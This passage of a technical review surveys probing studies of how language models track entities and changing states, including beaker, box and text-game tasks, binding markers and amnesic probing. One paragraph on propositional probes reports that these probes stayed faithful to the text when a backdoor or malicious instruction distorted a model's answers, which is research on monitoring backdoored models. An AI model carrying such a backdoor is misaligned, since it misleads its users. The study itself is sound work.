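| The chest is empty | unknown | false | true |
| The apple has been eaten | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A probe that recovers the last column needs more than the words of the latest sentence, which doesn't mention the chest.

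### Beakers and text games

Li and colleagues used two collections of text, one of which was Alchemy. Each Alchemy text begins by listing the contents of seven beakers in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". Instructions written by people follow, telling the reader to drain, pour or mix the liquids. Because the list is complete, only one situation is possible after each instruction.

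TextWorld is a program that generates text adventure games. A player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up, and the text records each action and the game's reply. Li and colleagues trained on 4,000 playthroughs of 79 games and tested on 500 playthroughs of nine others. The rooms had the same layout in every game, but the objects varied. Some facts are unknown because the player hasn't yet seen the whole house. To label them, the researchers trained another BART model to predict each game's facts from its text, and marked a fact as unknown when that model was unsure. The labels may therefore match what a BART-like model can infer, which could raise the scores a little.

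Before probing, they fine-tuned BART and T5 on these texts, meaning that they trained the models further, to predict the next instruction or the next turn of the game. They then froze the encoder, the part of the model that reads the text, and trained a probe with three parts:

truth value of φ = classifier(embed(φ), loc(φ, E(x)))

Here φ is a proposition and E(x) is the set of hidden states for the text x. The *proposition embedder*, embed, writes φ as a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", runs it through the same encoder and averages the output. The *localiser*, loc, selects the hidden states that might contain information about φ and averages them. For Alchemy, it uses the tokens that describe the beaker at the start of the text, and for TextWorld, it uses every mention of the things φ describes.

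The *classifier* is linear. For a beaker whose localised vector is h, it chooses the amount v and colour c that give the highest value of

embed("the first beaker has v c") · (Wh + b)

where W and b are the trained weights. For TextWorld, it computes a score for each of the labels true, false and unknown, and chooses the highest.

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the embedder. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoded sentences with a list of numbers for the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, processed by a small trained network, BART's score fell from 75.0 to 45.7 per cent of beakers. A linear probe therefore decodes the beakers' contents much better when they are described by sentences the model itself has encoded.

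### Two ways of counting

The *entity score* is the percentage of beakers (or, in TextWorld, of things and pairs of things) for which the probe gets every proposition right. The *whole-state score* is the percentage of texts for which it gets every proposition right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
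| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned network without pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The entity scores overstate how well the models track changes, because most entities never change. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so predicting that nothing changes would still be correct for 62.7 per cent of beakers. T5's 75.5 per cent is only 13 points better than that, and 11 points better than a random network. Predicting no change earns no credit under whole-state scoring, because it gets at least one beaker wrong. Whole-state scoring is also strict, since a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a probe were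 right about each beaker 75.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seven right 0.755⁷ = 14 per cent of the time, almost exactly T5's whole-state score.

Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining contributes much more than fine-tuning. The TextWorld scores support this, since T5 without fine-tuning recovered 38.9 per cent of whole states, while the fine-tuned network without pretraining recovered only 14.4 per cent. On Alchemy, T5 without fine-tuning recovered only 4.3 per cent of whole states, so the evidence for what it learned from ordinary text comes mainly from the entity score.

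The strongest results are for properties in TextWorld, such as whether a door is open or locked. The probe on T5 got all of a text's properties right 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35.4 per cent for a random network. It did much worse on relations, such as which object is in which container, getting all of them right 54.4 per cent of the time.

### What happens to the beakers that change

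Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, divided the Alchemy results by what had happened to each beaker. In 62.7 per cent of cases, its contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9 per cent, it had held liquid and was now empty. They count both groups as trivial, because an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" shows the result whatever the beaker held. Only the remaining 12.4 per cent require combining the starting contents with the instructions. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of the trivial cases and 3.1 per cent of the remaining cases.

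Li and colleagues' own error analysis for BART fits this. The probe was wrong about 13.3 per cent of the unchanged beakers and 44.6 per cent of the changed ones. Together with Kim and Schuster's figures, this implies that nearly all the changed beakers it got right were empty. When the probe was wrong, it predicted an empty beaker 63.2 per cent of the time and the starting contents otherwise.

BART and T5 may still represent changes other than emptying. Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colours mix (red and green make brown), and Kim and Schuster themselves say the failure may come from the set-up. A linear probe may also be too simple to detect these changes. When Li and colleagues trained a BART decoder (the part of the model that writes text) to write out the final state, it got 53.5 per cent of whole states right, compared with 7.6 per cent for the linear probe. But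 the decoder is powerful enough that it could have worked out the effects of the instructions itself. For the emptied beakers, the hidden states at the start of the text evidently did contain some information from a later instruction.

Kim and Schuster object that many facts in TextWorld barely vary. For instance, the chest drawer is in the bedroom in every game. They report that always giving the most common answer from the training data is right 88.5 per cent of the time, which makes the probe's 96.9 per cent less impressive. This objection is weaker against the whole-state scores, because the most common answers produce a correct whole state less than 2 per cent of the time. However, a single action in TextWorld can also reveal a property, as "You open the chest" does. Li and colleagues note that only about half of the actions share words with any of the propositions, so copying words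 can't explain all of the results.

### Where the information is

Li and colleagues next changed the localiser to find out which hidden states carry the information. In Alchemy, they trained a separate probe for each token in the opening list. Probes on tokens describing the beaker whose state was being predicted did best, particularly on the colour word, while probes on tokens describing other beakers scored barely above the 32.4 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common state.

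The results for TextWorld were different. Li and colleagues paired each thing with another at random and tried, for example, to read whether the chest was open from mentions of the old key. For T5, the entity score fell only from 94.6 to 93.2 per cent and the whole-state score from 53.8 to 50.4. For BART, the entity score fell from 91.3 to 88.9 and the whole-state score didn't change. Li and colleagues still describe the information as roughly local to the thing it concerns, but the Alchemy results support that description far better than the TextWorld results do.

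The probe may do well at the wrong place because the encoder spreads information about the game over many tokens, so that the hidden states for "old key" also reflect what has happened to the chest. Many facts are also easy to guess from the proposition alone, but that explanation seems less likely, because guessing should fail on whole states and those scores held up too. Still, the test covered only things whose random partner also appeared in the text, and the paper doesn't give baselines for that smaller set, so it is hard to say how much of the score is guesswork.

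They also compared the first and last mentions of each thing in TextWorld. For T5, probing the last mention recovered 58.6 per cent of whole states and probing the first recovered 51.5, so even the first mention carried much of the information about the final state. This is possible because the encoders of BART and T5, like BERT, attend in both directions, so the hidden states for "the first beaker has 2 green" can include information from an instruction ten sentences later. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, later events cannot alter those hidden states, so the Alchemy probe, which reads only the opening list, could not detect the changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, find that left-to-right models gather the relevant information when the question appears instead of keeping a running state.

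### Emptying a beaker by transplant

To test whether the model uses these hidden states, Li and colleagues edited them and observed what the decoder wrote next. They fine-tuned and tested the models on a version of Alchemy with computer-generated instructions, so that a program could check the results.

Li and colleagues started with two texts that list the same beakers. The first text ends with an instruction that empties beaker 1, and the second with one that empties beaker 2. They encoded both texts, then replaced the hidden states for the opening description of beaker 2 in the first text with those from the second, creating a mixture that no real text produces. If the hidden states represent the beakers' current contents, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions to pour from, drain or mix either one.

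| Hidden states given to T5's decoder | Instructions that fit an empty beaker 1 | Instructions that fit an empty beaker 2 | Instructions that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Second text | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

The unmixed scores in the last column are well above zero because an instruction about a third beaker fits both conditions. Mixing raised the scores. BART's rose to 57.7 per cent, from 20.4 and 16.1 for the unmixed texts. Nothing in the first text mentions emptying beaker 2, so the transplanted hidden states must have changed what the model wrote, in the predicted direction.

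The experiment does not establish that the model uses the beaker's contents. Kim and Schuster point out that the transplanted beaker was always one that an instruction had drained. Its hidden states might carry only a trace of the word "drain", which would be enough to steer the decoder away from that beaker. Pouring would be a better test. If a beaker holds 2 units of red and another unit of red is poured in, its transplanted hidden states should lead the decoder to write instructions that suit 3 units. Li and colleagues also replaced the entire hidden states, not just the part that the linear probe reads, so the decoder may have reacted to something the probe doesn't measure.

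They leave open whether errors in these hidden states cause the errors in the model's output.

### Boxes without giveaways

Kim and Schuster responded to these problems by testing the model's answers without a probe. They set four conditions for the test. The final states should not resemble common patterns in training text, such as eggs ending up in a bowl. No single word or phrase should reveal the answer. Any examples shown to the model should share few words with the test. The model should not be able to succeed by copying an earlier answer and changing the nouns.

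One test describes seven boxes, each holding up to three of 100 everyday objects, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. Suppose Box 1 holds a book and Box 2 an apple. If someone moves the book into Box 2, the model should complete "Box 2 contains ___" with both objects and nothing else. No single operation empties a box, so the model can never ignore what came before. A fairly strong baseline is a program that guesses up to three objects from the clauses that mention the box.

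GPT-3 and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) mostly repeated the starting contents, so they did well on boxes whose contents hadn't changed and badly on the rest, much like the Alchemy baseline that assumes nothing changes. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 did better. It was still right more than a quarter of the time about boxes affected by seven operations, and its accuracy dropped only slightly when the examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test. It had more trouble with operations such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which require knowing what Box 1 contains. When the test included such operations, its accuracy quickly approached that of the guessing program as the number of operations grew.

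A model that fails a task may still have learned something useful for it. Millière and Buckner point out that a model can make errors despite having an ability, just as it can perform well without it. When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5 on the box task, it became almost perfect, whereas the same network trained from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on text had therefore given T5 something that made the task learnable. After fine-tuning on texts with at most two operations, T5 was right more than 45 per cent of the time on texts with more. But when the training and test texts also differed in phrasing, it did no better than guessing.

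### Does training on code help?

Kim and Schuster noticed that all the GPT-3.5 models they tested outperformed the GPT-3 models. The GPT-3.5 models had all been trained on a lot of code, while the GPT-3 models had been trained mainly on ordinary text. Human feedback couldn't explain the difference, because one of the successful models was trained without it. Programmers have to keep track of what each variable contains, so code might give a model more practice at tracking than prose does. Kim and Schuster also mention the idea that code supplies some grounding, which recalls Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests.

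OpenAI had published little about these models, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) repeated the comparison with open ones. It compared each model with a version its developers had trained further on code. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The code versions were clearly better for Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek with 7 billion, whose code version was trained on 2 trillion extra tokens. The gains were small for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and for Gemma. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave the correct contents for 64.9 per cent of the boxes that at least one operation had affected.

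Further training on mathematics made little difference. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right about 97.9 per cent of untouched boxes and 4.3 per cent of the others, and the second figure rose only to 5.9 per cent after training on arithmetic. Kim and colleagues warn that some of the mathematical datasets were tiny compared with the code, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference between mathematics and code. The study's main result also can't separate the effect of code from that of more training, because no model received an equal amount of extra prose.

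In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict how actions change the state of a text game, a task closer to TextWorld. They judged the model impressive but still unreliable. Models have since improved on the boxes task. Tang and colleagues chose the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for their 2026 experiments because it handles problems with several operations well.

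### Short stories and human readers

The box task reads more like a logic puzzle than a story, and neither box study formally tested people. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote templates for short stories about someone tidying a room. In a simple one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag, then moves it to a drawer. The hardest stories involve four objects and four places.

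Models and 48 people did two tasks. In the explicit task, they had to name the object's final location. In the implicit task, people chose between two options, and the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct continuation (Lila later takes the bookmark out of the drawer) than to an incorrect one (she takes it out of the bag).

People were right 75.3 per cent of the time on the explicit task and 79.3 per cent on the implicit one. Their explicit accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent on the simplest stories to 65.0 per cent on the hardest they saw. On the implicit task, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the accuracy of the Pythia family of models rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia matched people at 410 million parameters. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no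 mistakes on either task.

Replacing the objects with made-up words like "rint", or with absurd objects like a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three points, so familiar associations, such as keys belonging in boxes, don't explain these scores. The form of the question affected accuracy much more. Training the OLMo 2 models to follow instructions raised their explicit accuracy by up to 52 points but didn't improve their implicit accuracy, which fell from 88.5 to 78.0 per cent in the smallest model. Small models may therefore have failed the box task partly because they had to write out a list.

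The stories also allow a shortcut that Kim and Schuster's second condition was meant to prevent. A model can locate an object by finding the last sentence that moves it and taking the destination from there. This rule solves all eleven of the explicit examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print, including those with four objects. It doesn't solve the box task, where the model must combine several operations to list everything in a box. The implicit task allows a different shortcut. In three of the paper's examples, the incorrect continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could reject it just by preferring words already in the story. Success on these stories shows that a small model can find and use the relevant event, but not that it combines a series of events. Asking what the drawer contains at the end of the same stories would test that harder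 ability in natural prose.

The comparison with people is also uneven. People had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered a question about it from memory, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and said they had no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread. The human scores are therefore better evidence about memory under time pressure than about the upper limit of human understanding.

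The results also do not rule out a role for code. Pythia and OLMo 2 were both trained on some code, though far less than the code-trained models in the box studies. Settling the question would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with code and the other with the same amount of prose instead.

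## Do models update a state as they read, or work it out when asked?

A correct answer about Box 1 doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model could update its hidden states as it reads, so that they hold the current contents of every box after each sentence. Or it could work out the answer when asked. In that case, the hidden states for each sentence reflect only what that sentence reports, and attention collects information from the relevant sentences once a question names a box.

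A left-to-right model can't change a hidden state it has already computed, so it would have to store any updated state at later tokens. If the model updates a state as it reads, a probe at the end of the text, before the question, should be able to recover the contents of every box. If it works out the contents only when asked, a probe should succeed only after the question, and only for the box the question is about.

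Updating a running state one event at a time also requires at least one layer per event, because the model has to read the previous state from a lower layer. That would rule out a running state for a novel, but not for Tang and colleagues' version of the box task, which has at most twelve operations and uses models with dozens of layers.

### Looking for an inventory

In their version of the task, every operation names the objects it adds, removes or moves. They trained separate linear probes on each layer's hidden state at the last word of the question, which takes the form "Box 1 contains the". *Global* probes predict which of the seven boxes holds a given object, if any. *Local* probes predict only whether the object is in the box the question names, and *mention* probes predict whether the text mentions it at all. Each set has one probe for each of the 100 possible objects.

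Scored only on objects that the text mentions, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12). The local probes reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well, so the hidden state contains information about objects in other boxes that is not organized by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

However, chance is a poor baseline for the local probes. With seven boxes, most of the mentioned objects are outside the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about six times in seven. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that accuracy can overstate how well such probes perform, and they also report recall and precision. Recall is the share of the box's objects that the probes find, and precision is the share of the objects they report that are in the box.

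| Where the probe reads CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The probes in the first row test whether the model has updated a box's contents by the end of a sentence that changes them. Their accuracy nearly matches that in the last row, but most of the contents they predict are wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the same place had a recall of 51 per cent and a precision of 15 per cent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the contents only after reading the question.

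The first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because those probes read only the last layer. No later token can attend to that layer's output, so the model would have to keep any running state it needed later in an earlier layer. Another of their tests partly fills this gap. They trained probes on CodeLlama to read, at the box number in each sentence, the status of all objects mentioned so far. These probes did little better than random guessing, although similar probes could read the status of the object in the current sentence from layers 5 to 10.

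The model could still go through the events in order at the last word of the question, moving up the layers. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach and someone adds a watch. The probe should then find the peach alone in earlier layers, and the peach with the watch in later ones. Tang and colleagues looked for this in texts where the model had answered correctly, and didn't find it. Probes for earlier contents did worse than probes for the final contents, and they did not peak in earlier layers. Their moderate success needs no special explanation, because earlier and final contents overlap. (The peach is in both.)

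All of these probes tested the models without worked examples in the prompt, the setting where the models perform worst. When one operation had affected the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave its exact contents 28.8 per cent of the time without examples and 91.3 per cent with two. CodeLlama did so 5.1 per cent of the time, or 12.6 per cent when the researchers left out empty boxes, which are hard to describe given the question's wording. Tang and colleagues also found signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama does the task. The search for a running state is worth repeating with Llama and two examples, because a model that rarely succeeds may have no such state to find.

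### How a model links an object to its box

Without an inventory, the model needs some way to find the right objects in the earlier text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the hidden state at each name or country is a sum of two vectors:

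name: f(Alice) + b(k)

country: g(France) + c(k)

The first vector in each sum represents the word, and the second is a marker for the pair the word belongs to, with k = 0 for the first pair and k = 1 for the second. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches hers.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c(1) − c(0) by averaging over many texts. They added it to the hidden state for "France" and subtracted it from the one for "Thailand". This swapped the markers without changing the words. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because it put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' markers as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the model does use the markers.

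Markers estimated from one task partly work in another. In texts with three pairs, markers from the same task gave 88 per cent accuracy, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, and those from a task about short biographies gave 47 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model links words in a different way.

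Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the steps of retrieval in LLaMA-7B, using boxes whose contents never change. Suppose the text puts an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and then asks what Box F contains. Four groups of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer, take part in turn:

1. At the first "F", heads collect information about the clause that mentions it.
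2. At the "F" in the question, heads attend to the first "F" and pick this information up.
3. At the last word of the question, heads fetch it from the second "F".
4. Other heads at the last word use it to attend to "apple", which the model then outputs.

The heads pass along the apple's position in the list, not the word "apple" or the letter F. The circuit has 72 heads, and with all the others disabled, the model was still right 66 per cent of the time, the same as the full model. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero.

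In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) later found similar markers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories whose characters see only some of what happens to an object. The model marks each character, object and state with its place in the order of mention. When asked what a character believes, the model first retrieves the marker of the right state and then the word for that state. If the text adds that one character can see another, a further marker lets the model retrieve what the observed character did, which is a kind of update that also works by looking back.

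Models use more than order of mention to find an item. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that position works well for items near the beginning or end of a list but is imprecise in the middle. The models combine position with two more precise signals. One identifies an item by the word it is paired with, and the other points directly to the item.

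### Reading a whole proposition

Researchers can also use markers to read complete statements from hidden states. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. In a text where Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, one linear probe finds the names and another finds the occupations. The method then pairs each occupation with a name by measuring how well their markers match, which produces a list of propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

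The probes were trained on simple template sentences about two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations. They were scored with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number in either. If a probe gets five of six propositions right and adds a wrong one, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored within 10 per cent of what the model scored when asked directly. When a malicious instruction, a backdoor or gender bias distorted the model's answers, the probes stayed closer to the text than those answers did.

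These results could occur without a running state. A separate program pairs the names with the jobs, so the full proposition need not exist in any one hidden state. The model could do the same pairing when it is asked a question. The texts also describe fixed situations, and Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to later work. If Greg gave up nursing to become a cook, the program would list both jobs, because it has no step for discarding outdated ones.

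### Adding an object, removing an object

According to Tang and colleagues, CodeLlama treats "Put the watch into Box 1" much like an opening description. It uses partly different attention heads to link the watch to its box, but passes the watch's position along in the same directions of the hidden state. The sentence therefore adds a second link to Box 1 instead of revising a list of its contents. The model has trouble merging the old and new contents. On texts with one such sentence, the first object it named was right 91 per cent of the time, but its full answer was right only 19 per cent of the time, because it usually gave either the original objects or the new ones, but not both.

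Removal requires another mechanism, since a link from the opening description would still retrieve the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared the model's raw scores for each object with and without the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell in the ranking, though not as far, when the question was about a different box.

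Tang and colleagues call this a removal tag and located it with probes and an intervention. Probes could detect whether an object was present or removed at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence, and did better at the box number. But CodeLlama still left the object out when they erased that information at the box number, and listed the object again only when they erased it at the object's name. The model therefore uses a tag attached to the object, not to its place in a particular box.

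When a sentence says that an object has been removed, the model tags the object's word, and the tag lowers that word's score for every box. This causes no errors in the standard task, because each object appears in only one box. But suppose Box 0 holds a pill, Box 3 holds a jar and another pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0. The links from the opening description still connect Box 3 to both of its objects, but the tag lowers the score for "pill" there too, so the model answers that Box 3 contains only the jar. CodeLlama made this error in 56 per cent of such texts and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 per cent.

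Tang and colleagues predicted errors in two other situations and wrote 300 texts for each of the three. For the texts where the model failed, they erased the tag at the object's name in a single layer. The repair figures are for the layer where erasing it worked best.

| Situation | CodeLlama: failed | CodeLlama: failures repaired | Llama: failed | Llama: failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
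| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't hold it | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold a pill and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach and puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The second situation is the clearest test. In the first, a human reader might also assume that the writer had named the wrong box and meant that the hat was removed. The third is evidence that the tag doesn't fully explain the larger model's behaviour. A tag that ignores the order of events should keep the peach out of the model's answer even after someone puts it back, but Llama almost never made that mistake. (Its 50 per cent repair rate is based on only about three failures.) Something in the larger model evidently lets the later sentence override the earlier one. Tang and colleagues tried to trace the rest of the removal mechanism but could not.

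### Models that do combine changes

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) got a different result with a more abstract task. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on text and some starting from random weights, on sequences of up to 100 reorderings of three or five objects. After each reordering, the model had to output the new order.

They worked out in advance what a probe should find under several possible methods. A model that took the events one at a time would know the order after one more event at each layer. A model could also combine neighbouring events first. Take three objects in the order A B C and four swaps:

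| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and second | B A C |
| Second and third | B C A |
| First and second | C B A |
| First and third | A B C |

The first two swaps together move the first object to the end. The last two together move the last object to the front. One layer can work out both of these combinations at once, and the next layer can combine them into "no change", without using the order after the third swap. In general, if h(t, l) is what the model holds at event t and layer l, then

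h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) followed by h(t, l − 1)

Each layer doubles the number of events covered, so seven layers are enough for 128. In a sequence of 100 events, a probe at layer 6 should recover the order as it stood after the first 64 events if the model uses this method, but only the order after the first six if it processes one event per layer.

The probes' accuracy rose roughly as the doubling method predicts. Replacing hidden states with those from another sequence gave a matching pattern. Some models also used a shortcut, first working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could learn different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas stress that each method must produce these patterns, but that other methods might produce them too. They found no evidence that any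 model went through the events one by one.

### Why the two results differ

Tang and colleagues suspect the main reason is that some instructions name the objects they move and others don't. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the object and its destination, so a model can retrieve the answer from that sentence. An instruction to swap the first and second objects names neither, and its effect depends on everything that came before. This explanation is plausible and fits the trouble Kim and Schuster's models had with "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2". But Tang and colleagues named the objects in every operation, so they didn't test it. Running their probes on texts that move objects without naming them would test it directly.

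Training differs too, and may matter more. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the complete state after every event, not to answer a later question, so a model that delayed computing the state would have been penalised immediately. In ordinary text, by contrast, the contents of six other boxes are irrelevant to most of the words a model has to predict. If someone trained CodeLlama to list the contents of all seven boxes after every sentence, it might well learn to update a state as it reads, even with every object named.

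GPT-2, Pythia, CodeLlama and Llama all read from left to right, so reading direction can't explain this contrast. But the BART and T5 encoders that Li and colleagues probed in 2021 read in both directions, so the failure to find a running state in CodeLlama doesn't contradict the Alchemy results.

### How much simulation is left?

Li, Guo and Andreas use "simulation" to mean computing each state in turn from the one before. Neither study found simulation in that sense. CodeLlama and Llama appear to collect separate reports when asked a question, and the permutation models combine events in groups rather than one at a time. Both would count as simulation under a looser definition, which requires only that a model's answers match what would be true in the situation, but that definition describes the output and not how the model produces it.

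The models might still keep a running state that the probes couldn't detect. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form, as the Othello board showed. A model could also spread the state over many tokens, storing each box's contents near where that box was last mentioned, so no single hidden state would contain the whole inventory. Tang and colleagues also probed at the final full stop of the last operation and at other words of the question, but the question's last word worked best. They did not train a probe that reads many tokens together.

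The test with the two pills doesn't depend on where in the model anyone probed. A model that kept a correct list of each box's contents, and used it to answer, would still report the pill in Box 3 after someone took one from Box 0. CodeLlama left it out more than half the time, which is stronger evidence against a running state than any failed probe. The evidence against one is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, which got most of those texts right and nearly always handled the returned peach correctly.

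A model can also keep a running state outside its hidden states by writing the contents of each box after every step. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the information at the box number, which the model could use to find where an object was removed from, becomes harder to read as the operations add up, and writing out the steps leaves less text to search. They did not test this explanation.

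## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Probes on CodeLlama read the removal tag best at the box number, yet erasing the tag there didn't change the model's answers. Evidently, a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Su and Zhang (2026) prove this with a minimal example in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an analysis of classifiers for drone videos. Suppose a hidden state consists of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the model outputs "yes" whenever Z is positive. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output.

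A trained network may carry a number like M simply because its word vectors already contained it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran their experiment with past-tense training data on networks that started from GloVe vectors and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A probe for tense was right 82.8 per cent of the time on one such network, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same design trained on as many sentences in mixed tenses. (Guessing gives 50.)

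The rules for sorting sentences by tense made some mistakes, so the training set was not perfectly uniform in tense. But most of the tense information was already in the GloVe word vectors, and the network mostly passed it on. When the same design was trained on the full data, starting from random word vectors instead of GloVe, the probe's score fell from 82.5 to 61.4.

Colour could be a similar case. In three of the five models that Loyola and colleagues tested, colour structure was clearest in the token vectors and weakened through the layers. One would expect this pattern if the models inherited colour structure without using it, but also if only the first few layers used it, so the trend across layers can't show which explanation is right.

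### Projecting a direction out

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its hidden states should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT this way. They first train a linear probe for the property. If w holds the probe's weights and h is a hidden state, they replace h with

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. Since w · h′ is always zero, the probe now gives the same output for every word.

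Removing one direction may not remove all the information about warmth, as the invented colour example shows. The hidden states were (3, 1) for *red*, (2, 2) for *orange* and (−2, 1) for *blue*, and the probe for warmth had weights of 0.2 and 0.2. Projecting that direction out gives (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1.5, 1.5). The old probe now gives all three words the same score, but a new probe can still separate *blue* from the others because only *blue* has a negative first number. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well leaves (0, 0) for every word, which removes warmth along with everything else the vectors contained.

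Elazar and colleagues repeat the procedure until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word. In the main test BERT can see that word in the sentence, so its normal accuracy is 94 per cent. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions.

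| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
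| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find where phrases start and end, but BERT predicts words just as well without that information when the words are visible in its input. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries were slightly useful when BERT had to fill a gap, the task it was trained on. Removing the information about phrase starts and ends then lowered accuracy by 0.82 and 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for removing random directions.

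The first row of the table shows how much other information the method can destroy. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for grammatical role and both sets of parts of speech, comparing repeated projection with two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average hidden state of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

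| Method | Grammatical role, targeted / random | Part of speech (45), targeted / random | Part of speech (12), targeted / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

These are again percentages of words predicted correctly. In the first two columns, repeated projection lowered accuracy less than removing random directions did, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses the properties. The gentler methods did, but removing grammatical roles lowered accuracy by only 15 or 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

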